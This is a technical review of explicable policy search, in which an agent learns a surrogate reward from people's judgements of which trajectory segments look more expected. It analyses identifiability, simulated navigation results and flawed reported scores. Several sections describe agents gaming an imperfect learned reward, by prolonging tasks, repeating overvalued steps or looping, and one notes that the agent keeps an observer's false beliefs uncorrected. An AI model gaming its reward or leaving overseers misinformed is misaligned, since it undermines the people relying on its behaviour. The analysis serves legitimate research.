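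In the exact objective, randomness never gives the agent a net bonus. In practice it could, if the learned u were inaccurate. For example, if the surrogate reward did not reflect how much a gusty area surprised the observer, the agent would still receive the entropy bonus for flying there.

*What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022), the dissertation that includes this work, relates the objective to more familiar problems. If every action has one certain outcome, the environment entropy disappears, leaving maximum entropy reinforcement learning with two rewards. If the observer also has accurate beliefs and shares the engineered reward, Gong says the problem reduces to standard reinforcement learning. This is nearly right for a single step. If a noisily rational observer expects actions with probability proportional to exp(r), the best policy chooses them with probability proportional to exp(r(1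 + 1/λ)). The agent ranks the actions as the observer does and picks the best one more often than the observer expects, but its choices are still somewhat random.

### Learning the surrogate reward from comparisons

The system learns u from expectation comparisons between segments of the agent's own trajectories. Because Gong and Zhang take exp(Σ u) to be proportional to the observer's probability, the softmax rule means something more specific here than it does for preferences, namely that people pick each segment in proportion to how probable they think it is. Someone who thinks a zigzag is three times as probable as a curve should call the zigzag more expected 75% of the time. This is a strong assumption, because someone with such a clear opinion might well give the same answer every time.

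Training minimises the same logarithmic penalty as for preferences, summed over all the answers. Gong and Zhang write this cross-entropy loss as

loss = −Σ [μ_1 log P(1 over 2) + μ_2 log P(2 over 1)].

The pair (μ_1, μ_2) is (1, 0) if the person picked the first segment and (0, 1) if they picked the second. In Christiano and colleagues' version, people can also call the segments equal, which gives (0.5, 0.5). If they say they can't compare the segments, the system drops the comparison. A tie is still informative because its loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two totals are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1.

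Gong and Zhang represent u by a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units each. The network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a spread for the surrogate reward. They clip the values to a fixed range and then normalise them. Christiano and colleagues also normalised their learned rewards, to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine the overall level. In Gong and Zhang's derivation, u is a log-probability in the same units as the two entropies, so rescaling it through normalisation changes its weight relative to them. Adjusting λ can't undo this, because λ multiplies all three.

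People's time is limited, so it matters which pairs they see. Gong and Zhang choose pairs about which the current model is uncertain, and there are two common ways to measure this uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the answers, used each to predict the choice for many pairs, and asked people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In *PEBBLE*, a system for learning from preferences with less feedback, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) also tried choosing the pairs for which the predicted probability of preferring one option to the other was closest to 50%.

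The evidence for this kind of selection is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that it worsened performance on some tasks. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, both methods did better than random selection for a simulated four-legged robot but not on simpler tasks. A pair can also be uncertain without being useful, for example if it shows behaviour that the agent will soon abandon.

### The training loop

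Gong and Zhang's algorithm starts with an untrained policy, an untrained model of the true dynamics, an untrained u and an empty store of experience. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and adds what happened to the store.
2. The system fits its model of T_A to the stored experience.
3. It selects pairs of segments from the store, asks which segment in each pair is more expected, and refits u to the answers. It continues until it has shown a set number of pairs.
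4. Once there is enough experience for a batch, it updates the policy using the reshaped reward.

The model of T_A, a second neural network, is needed only to compute the environment entropy. It predicts the next state as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean and a spread. The entropy depends only on the spread, and doubling the spread in one dimension increases the entropy by log 2, or 0.69. Gong and Zhang describe training this network to minimise the squared error of its one-step predictions. This works well for fitting the mean but does not by itself produce the correct spread, so the environment entropy may be the least reliable part of the reshaped reward.

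Gong and Zhang updated the policy with soft actor-critic, a maximum entropy method that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in detail in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. It trains two kinds of network. The critic estimates Q, the expected total of reward and entropy after the agent takes a given action in a given state. The actor is the policy, and each update moves it towards choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). The temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward, so a higher temperature makes the policy more random.

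The reshaped reward multiplies the policy entropy by λ, so the derivation requires the temperature α to equal λ. One number therefore sets both the weight on explicability and how randomly the agent acts. Haarnoja and colleagues warn that performance can drop sharply if the temperature does not suit the scale of the rewards, and they developed a way to adjust it automatically until the policy reaches a target entropy. If an explicable agent used this method, α would no longer equal λ, which would change the objective. Gong and Zhang chose λ by hand for each task and left automatic tuning to future work.

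Soft actor-critic learns efficiently because it reuses old experience, but this causes a problem when the reward is still being learned. A flight from early in training would carry a surrogate reward that the system calculated before it had asked most of its questions. Christiano and colleagues mostly avoided this by using methods that learn only from recent behaviour, which need much more of it. Lee and colleagues instead recalculated the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changed, which considerably improved performance in their test with the four-legged robot. Gong and Zhang adopted this relabelling, so each update of u applies to everything the agent has done so far.

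Relabelling corrects the stored rewards, but the system keeps using the same human answers throughout training. Those answers stay valid only if people's expectations don't change as they watch. Gong and Zhang assume that inaccurate beliefs do not easily change. They consider this reasonable for ingrained biases, but not when the observer merely lacks information that the agent has, such as the state of the traffic in Hanni and Zhang's taxi study.

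## When the learned reward is enough

Proposition 1 describes the ideal surrogate reward that unlimited comparisons would produce if people answered exactly according to the softmax rule. A real system has a limited number of answers, from people who may judge differently, so u can replace the human model only if several further conditions hold. Gong and Zhang state some of these as assumptions and leave others implicit. The numerical examples below are hypothetical, and conclusions about u without a cited source are this report's own analysis of the derivation.

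Several reward functions often fit people's answers equally well, no matter how many answers they give. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a reward partially identifiable. They note that the ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach. It first describes the rewards that produce identical comparisons, then examines which guarantees still hold. For explicable behaviour, the ambiguity in u matters only if two versions of u fit the same expectation comparisons but make the agent behave differently.

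### One value for several outcomes

When a drone tilts left in a gust, it may hold its course or drift, and the observer may find drifting much more surprising. But u depends only on the state and action, so it gives both outcomes the same value.

In principle, policy search needs no more than this. The agent chooses its actions but not their outcomes, so the outcomes affect the objective only through their average under the true dynamics. The correct value for each state and action is

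u(s, a) = Σ T_A(s′ | s, a) log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Changing a reward in a way that preserves its average over next states leaves Q unchanged, along with every policy that follows from Q.

This average goes out of date when the true dynamics change. In the wet floor example, one observer correctly believes that the robot slips on the short path with probability 0.01. Suppose a leak then raises the true probability to 0.3 and the observer doesn't notice. Their expectations don't change, but the correct value of u for the short path falls from −2.36 to −3.69, because slips that surprise the observer are now common.

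Suppose the robot keeps the old u and updates only its model of the dynamics. The environment entropy on the short path rises from 0.06 to 0.61, so the robot receives a bonus of 0.55 for the change when it should receive a penalty of 0.78. At λ = 1, with the task rewards still at 10 and 9, it would take the short path 34% of the time, up from 23%. The exact objective would lower the rate from 23% to 12%.

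The robot can't work out the new value of u from the old one. Suppose the true risk of slipping is 0.5, and one observer believes it is 0.1 while another believes it is 0.9. Both have an average log-probability of −1.20. If the true risk falls to 0.1, their averages become −0.33 and −2.08. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data determine only a reward's average over next states, its average in a new environment can take any value wherever the dynamics differ. The range is narrower for u because the observer's probabilities must add up to 1, but the example shows that u is still ambiguous.

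Giving u the next state as a third input would avoid this problem. If the observer hasn't noticed the leak, log T_H and log π_H are the same as before for each outcome, and the robot only has to average them again using the new dynamics. The robot would still lack values for outcomes that never occurred before the change.

The third input would also remove a bias from training. Suppose a tilt has two equally likely results, and the observer is 99% sure of one of them. The correct average of u is −2.31, halfway between log 0.99 and log 0.01. The observer repeatedly compares this gusty step with one they consider certain, for which u is 0. Under the softmax rule, they call the gusty step more expected 49.7% of the time when the result they expect occurs and 1.0% of the time when the other does, which averages 25.4%. A function of state and action alone best fits this percentage with a value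 of −1.08, less than half the correct penalty.

### The level and the scale

Adding a constant to u at every step doesn't affect comparisons of equally long segments, but it can change what the agent does. Suppose a short route has four steps with a u of −1 each, and a long route has eight steps with a u of −0.6 each. The short route has the higher total, −4 compared with −4.8. Adding 0.5 to every step makes the totals −2 and −0.8, so the long route then has the higher total.

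In the exact objective, each step's average contribution is minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive and an agent can't gain explicability by prolonging a flight. Normalising u to a mean of 0, as in Christiano and colleagues' system, can remove this safeguard, because every step that is more expected than average then has a positive value. The agent can raise its total by staying wherever its behaviour looks ordinary.

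Proposition 1 uses trajectories of different lengths to rule out the constant. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar result for comparisons of all possible segments, including empty ones. If someone picks a one-step segment over an empty one 10% of the time, the reward for that step must be log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. But it is hard to see how a person could judge whether a tilt to the left is more expected than an empty segment.

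Skalse and colleagues show that a different ambiguity, called potential shaping, remains if people compare only complete trajectories from the starting state. Potential shaping assigns a number to each state and adds to every step's reward the next state's number minus the current state's. Without discounting, the numbers for the intermediate states cancel in a trajectory's total reward, so people's answers don't change. The best policy doesn't change either, so this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Gong and Zhang's segments can start mid-flight but are never empty, so neither result applies to them exactly. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on segment length to future work.

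Normalisation also changes the scale of u. In the original wet floor example, where the observer believes the risk is 0.4, the exact values of u are −2.82 for the short path and −0.11 for the detour. Rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives −1 and 1. At λ = 1, the robot then takes the short path with probability 0.28 instead of 0.16. Now suppose the robot's experience also includes a third, equally common behaviour with a u of −10. The paths and the observer are unchanged, but the standard deviation grows, the gap between the two paths' values shrinks from 2 to 0.65, and the probability of taking the short path rises to 0.60.

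After this step, λ no longer has a fixed meaning, and the designer has to try several values to find a suitable one. Hanni and colleagues make the same complaint and add that rewards and entropies are on different scales. In their version, the designer sets a minimum task return instead of λ, and the agent maximises total u among policies that reach that minimum. Because they also drop both entropy terms, multiplying u by a positive number does not change which policy is best, though adding a constant to u still can.

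Another remedy is to ask people to judge single items as well as compare them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that predict a mean and a spread for each item. Comparisons alone can't determine the level of the means, or the scale of the means and spreads, because doubling them all leaves every predicted choice the same. The paper proves that judgements of whether single items pass two fixed thresholds determine both the level and the scale. For u, the thresholds could be probabilities. Asking whether a drone would make a certain move at least one time in ten, and at least one time in a hundred, would connect u to log 0.1 and log 0.01, although people may find such questions harder than comparisons.

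### Outcomes that the observer thinks impossible

Because the KL divergence can be infinite, the explicability score can differ greatly depending on whether the observer gives an event a tiny probability or a probability of 0. Suppose a gust blows the drone backwards once in every 1,000 steps. If one observer puts the chance at one in a million, this adds about 0.006 per step to the divergence. If another thinks it impossible, it adds infinity, although both observers might react in much the same way. When every route carries this risk, every policy scores minus infinity, so a slightly odd flight gets the same score as an absurd one.

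A noisily rational observer gives every action some probability but may still consider some outcomes impossible. This problem is most serious in tasks without randomness, such as those in classical planning. If an observer is certain that a robot's arm can lift a block but the arm always fails, a single attempt makes the divergence infinite. The older planning distances stay finite because they count differences instead of taking logarithms of probabilities.

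A designer can avoid infinite values by clipping u to a fixed range. With a lower limit of −10, the agent would treat an impossible event as if the observer gave it a chance of about 1 in 22,000; with a limit of −5, it would be about 1 in 150. The limit therefore influences how far the agent will go to avoid such events. Comparisons provide little help in choosing it, because both limits closely fit the answers of an observer who never picks the impossible segment.

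### Whether people judge by likelihood

The softmax rule assumes that people judge how expected a segment is by its probability. Ten heads in a row is as probable as any particular mixed sequence of ten coin tosses, but many people would call the run of heads less expected. In light turbulence, a perfectly straight flight may be the most probable one, yet an observer who expects a few wobbles might find it strange. If u is exact, the straight flight still has the highest total.

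The rule also implies that people become more certain as segments get longer. If one style of flying has a u that is 0.1 higher at each step, the predicted probability of picking it is 0.73 for ten-step segments and 0.99 for fifty-step segments. If someone actually picks it 73% of the time at both lengths, training would fit a gap of 0.1 per step to the shorter segments and 0.02 to the longer ones, so the scale of u would depend on segment length.

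*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) identifies a problem with predicting preferences by adding up rewards. The paper calls the total reward within a segment its partial return. In one example, the aim is to reach a goal quickly and each step has a reward of −1. A two-step segment towards the goal and a two-step segment away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the usual rule of comparing partial returns predicts no preference between them.

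Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, the expected return that a segment's actions lose compared with optimal ones. In the example, the regret is 0 for the segment towards the goal and 4 for the other. On preferences they collected from people in a grid world, the regret model predicted choices better than partial return did and tended to produce better policies. They also prove that partial return can fail to identify an equivalent reward when answers have no noise, when trajectories differ in length or when segments have only one step.

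Expectation comparisons may suffer less from this problem. An observer works out π_H by looking ahead, so log π_H already reflects where an action leads. If the observer expects the agent to approach the goal, a move away from it immediately has a low probability and a low u. However, Knox and colleagues asked people what they preferred, so we can't tell from their data whether people judge expectedness by likelihood.

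How inconsistent people's answers are also matters. Skalse and colleagues show that noise of the assumed kind reveals how large the differences in reward are, whereas perfectly consistent answers reveal only how the options rank. Two people who always pick a zigzag over a curve give identical answers, even if one thinks the zigzag is three times as probable and the other thinks it is a thousand times as probable. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar limit when the evidence is the behaviour of someone still learning. Without an assumption such as softmax noise, one can in general infer only their preferred action in each state.

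*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited comparisons may leave the reward ambiguous. In its model, an answer depends on the difference in reward, the attention the person pays to that difference and a default tendency to pick one option. If someone picks the zigzag 75% of the time, the log-odds are 1.10. The zigzag's reward may be 1.10 higher than the curve's, or the curve's may be 1 higher while a default of 2.10 favours the zigzag. More answers of the same kind can't show which explanation is right. Similarly, a habit of picking whichever clip looks smoother would become part of u, and the agent would try to satisfy it as if it were an expectation.

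### Expectations that change

The assumption of stable beliefs can fail quickly. Suppose the observer of the wet floor gives their belief in a 0.4 risk the same weight as having seen four slips in ten crossings. After 30 more crossings without a slip, they would estimate the risk at 4 in 40, or 0.1. The mismatch penalty for the short path would fall from 0.46 to 0.07. A u trained on all the answers would lie somewhere between the correct values and might not match the observer's expectations either before or after those 30 crossings.

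Asking again and discarding old answers would help if beliefs change slowly, but not much if the observer's expectations depend on what they have seen during the current flight, because u takes only the current state and action as inputs. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse rewards that depend on a whole trajectory, which could represent such expectations. The best policy for such a reward generally depends on the history too, so the agent has to search a much larger set of policies.

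An explicable agent may also help keep the observer's beliefs stable. The score rewards it for avoiding places where the dynamics would surprise the observer, who therefore sees little evidence against a false belief. The fixed-expectation schedule in Hanni and Zhang's taxi study had this effect. Keeping beliefs stable this way makes u more accurate but leaves the observer misinformed.

### Behaviour that nobody rated

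A surrogate reward u can be accurate on average and still produce a bad policy. If u is exact for 99 of every 100 steps in the comparisons and 10 too high for the other, its average error is only 0.1. But an agent that maximizes u has a strong incentive to repeat the overvalued step as often as possible.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a case with four actions whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. People compare the first two actions more than 500 times but compare the second with the third only once. That single answer has about a 27% chance of favouring the wrong action. The reward model may then score a feature shared by the first two actions as good, and the agent picks one of them instead of the fourth. This happens at least 13% of the time and lowers the agent's reward by at least 1, even though the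 model fits nearly all the answers well.

The paper's remedy is pessimism, which means keeping every reward function that fits the answers reasonably well and judging each policy by the least favourable one. In the four-action case, the expected loss then approaches zero as the number of comparisons grows.

Zhan and colleagues extend this method to general reward models, including neural networks. They prove that if the compared trajectories cover those of a target policy, the method can nearly match that policy given enough data. They also prove that some coverage condition of this kind is necessary. Covering each state and action separately can be enough when an agent observes its rewards directly, but may not be when it has only comparisons of trajectories. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the method scores each policy relative to a reference set of trajectories.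 The exact calculation is hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) draws a similar distinction for single-decision tasks. An agent that maximises the learned reward needs data on every policy that might look best, while a pessimistic agent needs data only on the optimal policy. Gong and Zhang's agent maximises the learned reward without pessimism, so its guarantee would require the broader data.

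Their training loop provides some of that coverage because people compare segments from the agent's own experience, so the comparisons follow the policy as it changes. But the loop stops collecting comparisons after a set number of pairs, and if the policy keeps changing, it may reach behaviour unlike anything people have compared. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead collects comparisons between a trusted reference policy and whichever policy is currently best under the learned reward. For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, the paper derives a limit on the total loss from acting on the imperfect reward during learning.

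Comparisons also have to connect different kinds of behaviour. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the Bradley-Terry rule determines the values of a fixed set of items up to one constant only if comparisons link them all. If people compared flights over a city only with each other, and flights over a lake only with each other, each group would have its own unknown constant. The agent's choice between the city and the lake would then depend on the relative values the neural network happened to give the two groups.

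Longer training doesn't necessarily help. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward beyond a certain point often lowers performance on the true objective. It proposes an early-stopping rule that provably avoids this decline.

Success during training doesn't guarantee that u can be reused either. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) show in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward can appear to work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new policy from scratch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that policies learned from human feedback can be useful, but that the reward is only partially identified and limited to what the comparisons cover.

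### A reward that resembles an advantage

An action's optimal advantage in a given state is the best return an agent can expect after taking that action, minus the best return it can expect from that state. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage.

Log π_H is a soft version of this quantity. Under the maximum entropy model of a noisily rational observer, the expected policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q comes from the observer's own reward and believed dynamics. Taking logarithms gives

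log π_H(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

If Q is 10 for the detour and 7.80 for the short path, V is about 10.1. Subtracting V from each Q gives about −0.11 and −2.30, which are the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1, the observer's expectations in the wet floor example.

Gong and Zhang's agent therefore uses an advantage, plus a term for surprising outcomes, as a reward and sums it over time. This seems to count the future twice, because an advantage already includes an action's later consequences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied the same practice in preference learning in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They reasoned that if people's preferences follow regret but designers assume they follow partial return, the system will learn an approximation of the advantage, which the designers will mistake for the reward.

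Knox and colleagues prove that mistaking a learned advantage function for a reward function doesn't change the set of optimal policies if the highest advantage in every state is exactly 0. The best possible return from any state is then also 0, so the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal, whatever the discount factor. Using the advantage as a reward can also speed up learning, because the immediate reward is enough to identify the best action. In tests on 100 small tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from a learned advantage than from the true reward.

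Log π_H doesn't meet this condition by itself. If the observer considers four directions equally likely, each has a value of log 0.25, or −1.39. If the agent picks among them as the observer expects, adding its policy entropy of 1.39 brings the total to 0. More generally, without the engineered reward and at a temperature of 1, the soft value of any state is log Σ π_H(a | s) = log 1 = 0. When the observer's beliefs about the dynamics are accurate, the entropy terms therefore give Gong and Zhang's score a soft counterpart of the property in Knox and colleagues' theorem. A dynamics mismatch gives some steps a negative total, so the agent has to look ahead to avoid them.

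The entropy terms therefore matter more than they may seem to. Hanni and colleagues drop them to avoid tuning their weights, and acknowledge that this makes the agent's behaviour less varied. Using u alone also discourages the agent from entering open spaces. Ten steps where the observer considers four directions equally likely incur a total penalty of about 14, while ten steps along a corridor where the observer is certain of the direction incur none, even if the agent does nothing in either place that conflicts with the observer's expectations.

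The condition can also fail because the learned values contain errors. Knox and colleagues explain the effect using loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. In a deterministic task without discounting, a loop whose learned values add up to a positive total gives the agent a reason to continue forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish, even if the true reward favours continuing.

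They tested this in 1,080 training runs, comparing an agent that used the learned function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest value. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and the loops correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. Explicable policy search can't just take the action with the highest value, because the agent would ignore the engineered reward and any dynamics mismatch further ahead.

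Knox and colleagues recommend adding steps with a reward of 0 after the end of each episode and including them in the clips people compare. For example, a clip might show a drone that lands after one step and stays on the ground for two more. Adding a constant to the reward for every flying step changes this clip's total less than it changes the total of a clip with three flying steps, so people's answers provide evidence about the level. In their experiments, the highest value in each state moved closer to 0 but did not reach it in every state. The remedy suits u particularly well, because an observer who is certain that a finished flight stays finished gives each extra step a probability of 1, and log 1 is 0.

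### One goal and one environment

A person's reward can remain useful when a task changes, because it describes what they value and not how to achieve it. The surrogate reward is less flexible. Suppose an observer expects a delivery robot to turn left at a junction with probability 0.9, because its destination is on the left. The log π_H part of u is −0.11 for a left turn and −2.30 for a right turn. If the destination moves to the right, these values should swap. A robot that keeps the old u will receive a penalty for turning right, even though the observer now expects it to.

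If the observer doesn't know about a change in the environment, the values for each outcome stay valid and only their average changes, as with the leak. If the observer does know, T_H changes, and π_H probably changes with it because the observer now expects a different response. New comparisons would then be needed even if the goal and the person's reward had stayed the same.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that even ordinary rewards can be difficult to transfer when a system infers them from demonstrations and applies them in environments with different dynamics. When all the dynamics revealed the same information about the reward, learning in one environment was enough. As the dynamics became more diverse, methods that learned in a single environment increasingly plateaued because the reward they inferred was biased. The paper proposes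 choosing several informative environments for the demonstrations. This would help with u only if the system also learned how people's expectations vary between environments.

Treating u as a record of what people want would also be a mistake. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a hypothetical person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. The person wrongly believes a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so they prefer to see it move left. A system that interprets their choices as advantages and assumes their beliefs are correct will infer a large reward on the left. Marklund and Van Roy propose a different model of choice to separate goals from beliefs. In explicable policy search, a high value on the left is correct because the person expects the robot to go there, but another robot should not use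 it as evidence of what the person wants.

| Condition | What breaks without it | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The true dynamics stay the same | The average in u(s, a) goes out of date | Make u depend on the next state |
| The answers determine the level of u, or all episodes have the same length | The agent may prolong or shorten its task | Include zero-reward steps after the end |
| u keeps the scale of log-probabilities | λ has no fixed meaning | Use threshold questions, or set a minimum task return |
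| The observer gives some probability to everything that can happen | The score becomes minus infinity | Clip u, at a limit the designer must choose |
| People choose in proportion to likelihood | Habits and inattention enter u, and its scale is wrong | None from comparisons alone |
| Expectations stay stable | Old answers no longer fit | Ask again, or model how beliefs change |
| Comparisons cover the behaviour that the agent considers | Errors in u attract the agent | Compare the current policy with a trusted one, or use pessimism |
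| The goal stays the same | u penalises the newly expected actions | Collect new comparisons, or learn the person's reward separately |

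## Tests in simulation with artificial humans

Knowing exactly what the observer believes makes it easier to test whether a learned u works. Researchers can therefore write the human model themselves and have a program use it to answer the expectation comparisons. The agent sees only the answers, but the researchers can calculate the expected policy and check how close the agent came to it.

Gong and Zhang built four navigation tasks of this kind on a continuous square map with sides seven units long. The agent starts in the upper left corner. Each action sets its speed and direction, and random noise disturbs every move. The agent earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for falling into a pit. It also loses 1 at every step, and each action earns a reward that depends on how far it takes the agent towards the goal.

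| Domain | Map | True dynamics | Observer's false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal in the upper right corner, with a pit in between | Moves are equally noisy everywhere | Moves are less steady near the pit, so the agent may fall in |
| 2 | The same, but with the pit one square lower, so the agent can pass on either side | As in domain 1 | As in domain 1 |
| 3 | Goal in the lower right corner, with an icy path along the top and a sandy path down the left | The agent moves well on ice but easily gets stuck on sand | The agent slips on ice but handles sand easily |
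| 4 | As in domain 3 | The agent moves well on ice and slowly on sand | As in domain 3 |

Domains 3 and 4 also have a pit at the far end of the icy path, and the observer overestimates the danger of falling into it.

All four observers share the engineered reward, so only their beliefs about the dynamics are wrong. Gong and Zhang argue that this simplification shouldn't affect the results, because u can encode differences in both beliefs and preferences. The derivation supports this, but no test combines a false belief with a different preference, and that combination is the main reason for learning u instead of learning beliefs and preferences separately.

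### Routes and returns

Gong and Zhang compared their agent with three others. One used soft actor-critic to maximise the engineered reward and ignored the observer. Another used Christiano and colleagues' method to learn a reward from the expectation comparisons and ignored the engineered reward. The third used policy shaping, a 2013 method that trains one policy on each source of information and multiplies the two policies. The table gives each agent's average return over 100 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

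| Agent | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable policy search | 95.53 (1.88) | 94.07 (2.43) | 96.80 (1.16) | 92.37 (1.80) |
| Soft actor-critic | 97.46 (1.53) | 95.65 (1.98) | 94.47 (2.77) | 93.27 (2.03) |
| Comparisons alone | 74.51 (29.92) | 23.28 (43.71) | −50.76 (56.49) | 26.52 (49.02) |
| Policy shaping | 93.91 (3.55) | 95.55 (3.17) | −178.76 (63.88) | 90.11 (14.79) |

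In domains 1 and 2, soft actor-critic took the shortest path, while the explicable agent detoured around the pit. This route differed from both the optimal route and the expected one, and the agent lost less than two points by taking it.

Comparing domains 3 and 4 is more informative, because the observer has the same beliefs in both. In domain 4, where sand only slows the agent down, the explicable agent took the sandy path that the observer expected and gave up about 0.9 points. In domain 3, where it would probably have got stuck in the sand, it took the icy path instead. The agent therefore conformed to the same expectation only when the loss from doing so was small.

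The explicable agent also got a higher return than soft actor-critic in domain 3. Soft actor-critic must have stopped short of the best policy, because no agent could get a higher return than one that maximised it perfectly. The standard deviations describe repeated runs of trained agents, so they don't show how much the averages would change with retraining. Differences of one or two points may not mean much.

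The agent that learned from comparisons alone did badly in every task. Gong and Zhang explain that rewards in these tasks are sparse or delayed, which makes it hard to work out which steps deserve the credit. Their plots of the learned u show considerable uncertainty, and they conclude that it is a poor guide by itself but a good supplement to the engineered reward. The learned u therefore replaced the human model only in a limited sense. An exact u determines the observer's whole distribution over trajectories, but the learned u could not reliably bring the agent even to a goal that the observer expected it to reach. The engineered reward brought the agent to the goal, and u adjusted the route it took.

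### Why multiplying two policies fails

Policy shaping did about as well as the other methods in domains 1 and 2, but its return of −178.76 in domain 3 is worse than the penalty for falling into the pit. Gong and Zhang attribute this to multiplying the two policies' probabilities. Suppose that, at the fork, the policy for the engineered reward gives the sand a probability of 0.1 and the ice 0.9, while the policy learned from the observer gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both products are 0.09, so after rescaling the agent takes each path with a probability of 0.5, even though each policy strongly favours one path.

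The same rule works well when the policies agree. If both give the ice a probability of 0.9, the products are 0.81 and 0.01, and the combined policy takes the ice 99% of the time. In domain 4 the policies disagree again, but both paths lead to the goal, which is probably why policy shaping still earned 90.11 there.

When the two policies are simply multiplied, the tie arises whatever λ is, as Gong and Zhang say, but a designer could break it by raising one of the policies to a power. Squaring the observer's policy gives products of 0.081 for the sand and 0.009 for the ice, so the agent would take the sand 90% of the time. The probabilities still wouldn't show how much better one choice is than the other. A preference of 0.9 for the ice could reflect a small saving in time or the difference between arriving and getting stuck. Explicable policy search adds the rewards before looking for a policy,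 so it takes the full loss from getting stuck into account.

Each of the two policies also assumes that the agent will keep following it. Stepping onto the ice may be the best choice for an agent that will cross it directly, but not for one that will toss another coin at the next step.

### Changing λ and correcting the beliefs

Gong and Zhang tuned λ by hand in each domain, between 2.0 and 2.8, to bring out the differences from the other methods, so the results above show what the method can do with a well-chosen λ. In a separate test, they varied λ from 0 to 3.0. The agent's routes were close to those of soft actor-critic at low values and moved towards the observer's expectations as λ increased, as expected from the objective. Gong and Zhang published only pictures of these routes, so we can't tell how much return the agent gives up for each gain in explicability.

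Gong and Zhang also ran a control in which the observer's beliefs were correct. The explicable agent then behaved like soft actor-critic in all four domains and learned slightly faster, which they attribute to useful guidance from u. The control matters because the two entropy terms in the agent's reward could have caused detours by themselves. Since the detours disappeared when the observer's beliefs were correct, the false beliefs must have caused them.

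### The reported explicability scores

Gong and Zhang also report an explicability score for each agent, and their method has the highest score in every domain. They say they calculated the scores as minus the KL divergence, using the artificial observers' models. A KL divergence is never negative, so these scores should never be above zero, but most of them are close to 90. The table shows each score, followed in brackets by how far it falls below the same agent's average return.

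| Agent | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable policy search | 94.87 (0.66) | 92.10 (1.97) | 94.72 (2.08) | 92.17 (0.20) |
| Soft actor-critic | 92.57 (4.89) | 91.00 (4.65) | 91.88 (2.59) | 90.77 (2.50) |
| Comparisons alone | 73.01 (1.50) | 20.94 (2.34) | −50.79 (0.03) | 26.49 (0.03) |
| Policy shaping | 89.17 (4.74) | 90.66 (4.89) | −181.46 (2.70) | 90.11 (0.00) |

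In all sixteen cases, the score equals the return or is up to five points lower. The scores are most likely returns minus a small penalty for inexplicable behaviour, although this is an inference from the numbers and Gong and Zhang don't describe the scores that way. Their formula includes an unspecified constant, which could push the scores above zero but would not make them follow the returns so closely. Coincidence is also implausible. In domain 3, the returns of the agent that learned from comparisons alone have a standard deviation of 56, so even two separate batches of 100 runs would usually have averages several points apart, but the agent's score and return differ by 0.03.

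If the inference is correct, the bracketed numbers are the better measure of explicability, and they change the ranking. Explicable policy search has the smallest penalty in domains 1 and 2. In domains 3 and 4, the agent that learned from comparisons alone has a smaller penalty than explicable policy search, as one might expect since it has no other aim, and policy shaping has the smallest of all in domain 4. Explicable policy search still has a smaller penalty than soft actor-critic in every domain, which is evidence that it makes behaviour more explicable than ordinary reinforcement learning does, but the bracketed numbers don't support the claim that it is the most explicable of the four methods.

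It is also uncertain whether the penalty is a KL divergence. The agent that learned from comparisons alone averaged −50.76 in domain 3, probably because it often got stuck on sand. An observer who thinks sand is easy should find getting stuck very surprising, so the divergence should be large.

### A missing comparison

None of the three rival agents adds a reward learned from comparisons to the engineered reward. Gong and Zhang say that soft actor-critic and Christiano and colleagues' method could not use both signals because their formats differ, but their own method normalises the learned reward, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the engineered one. Anyone could do the same with Christiano and colleagues' reward. If soft actor-critic then optimised the sum, its objective would already include policy entropy and would differ from that of explicable policy search only in the environment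 entropy.

The environment entropy term can't explain the detours in domains 1 and 2. The true noise is the same everywhere on those maps, so the term adds the same amount to every step and can't favour one route over another of equal length. The simpler agent would probably have made similar detours. The tests therefore support adding a reward learned from expectation comparisons to the engineered reward, but they give little evidence for the combination that the KL divergence produces.

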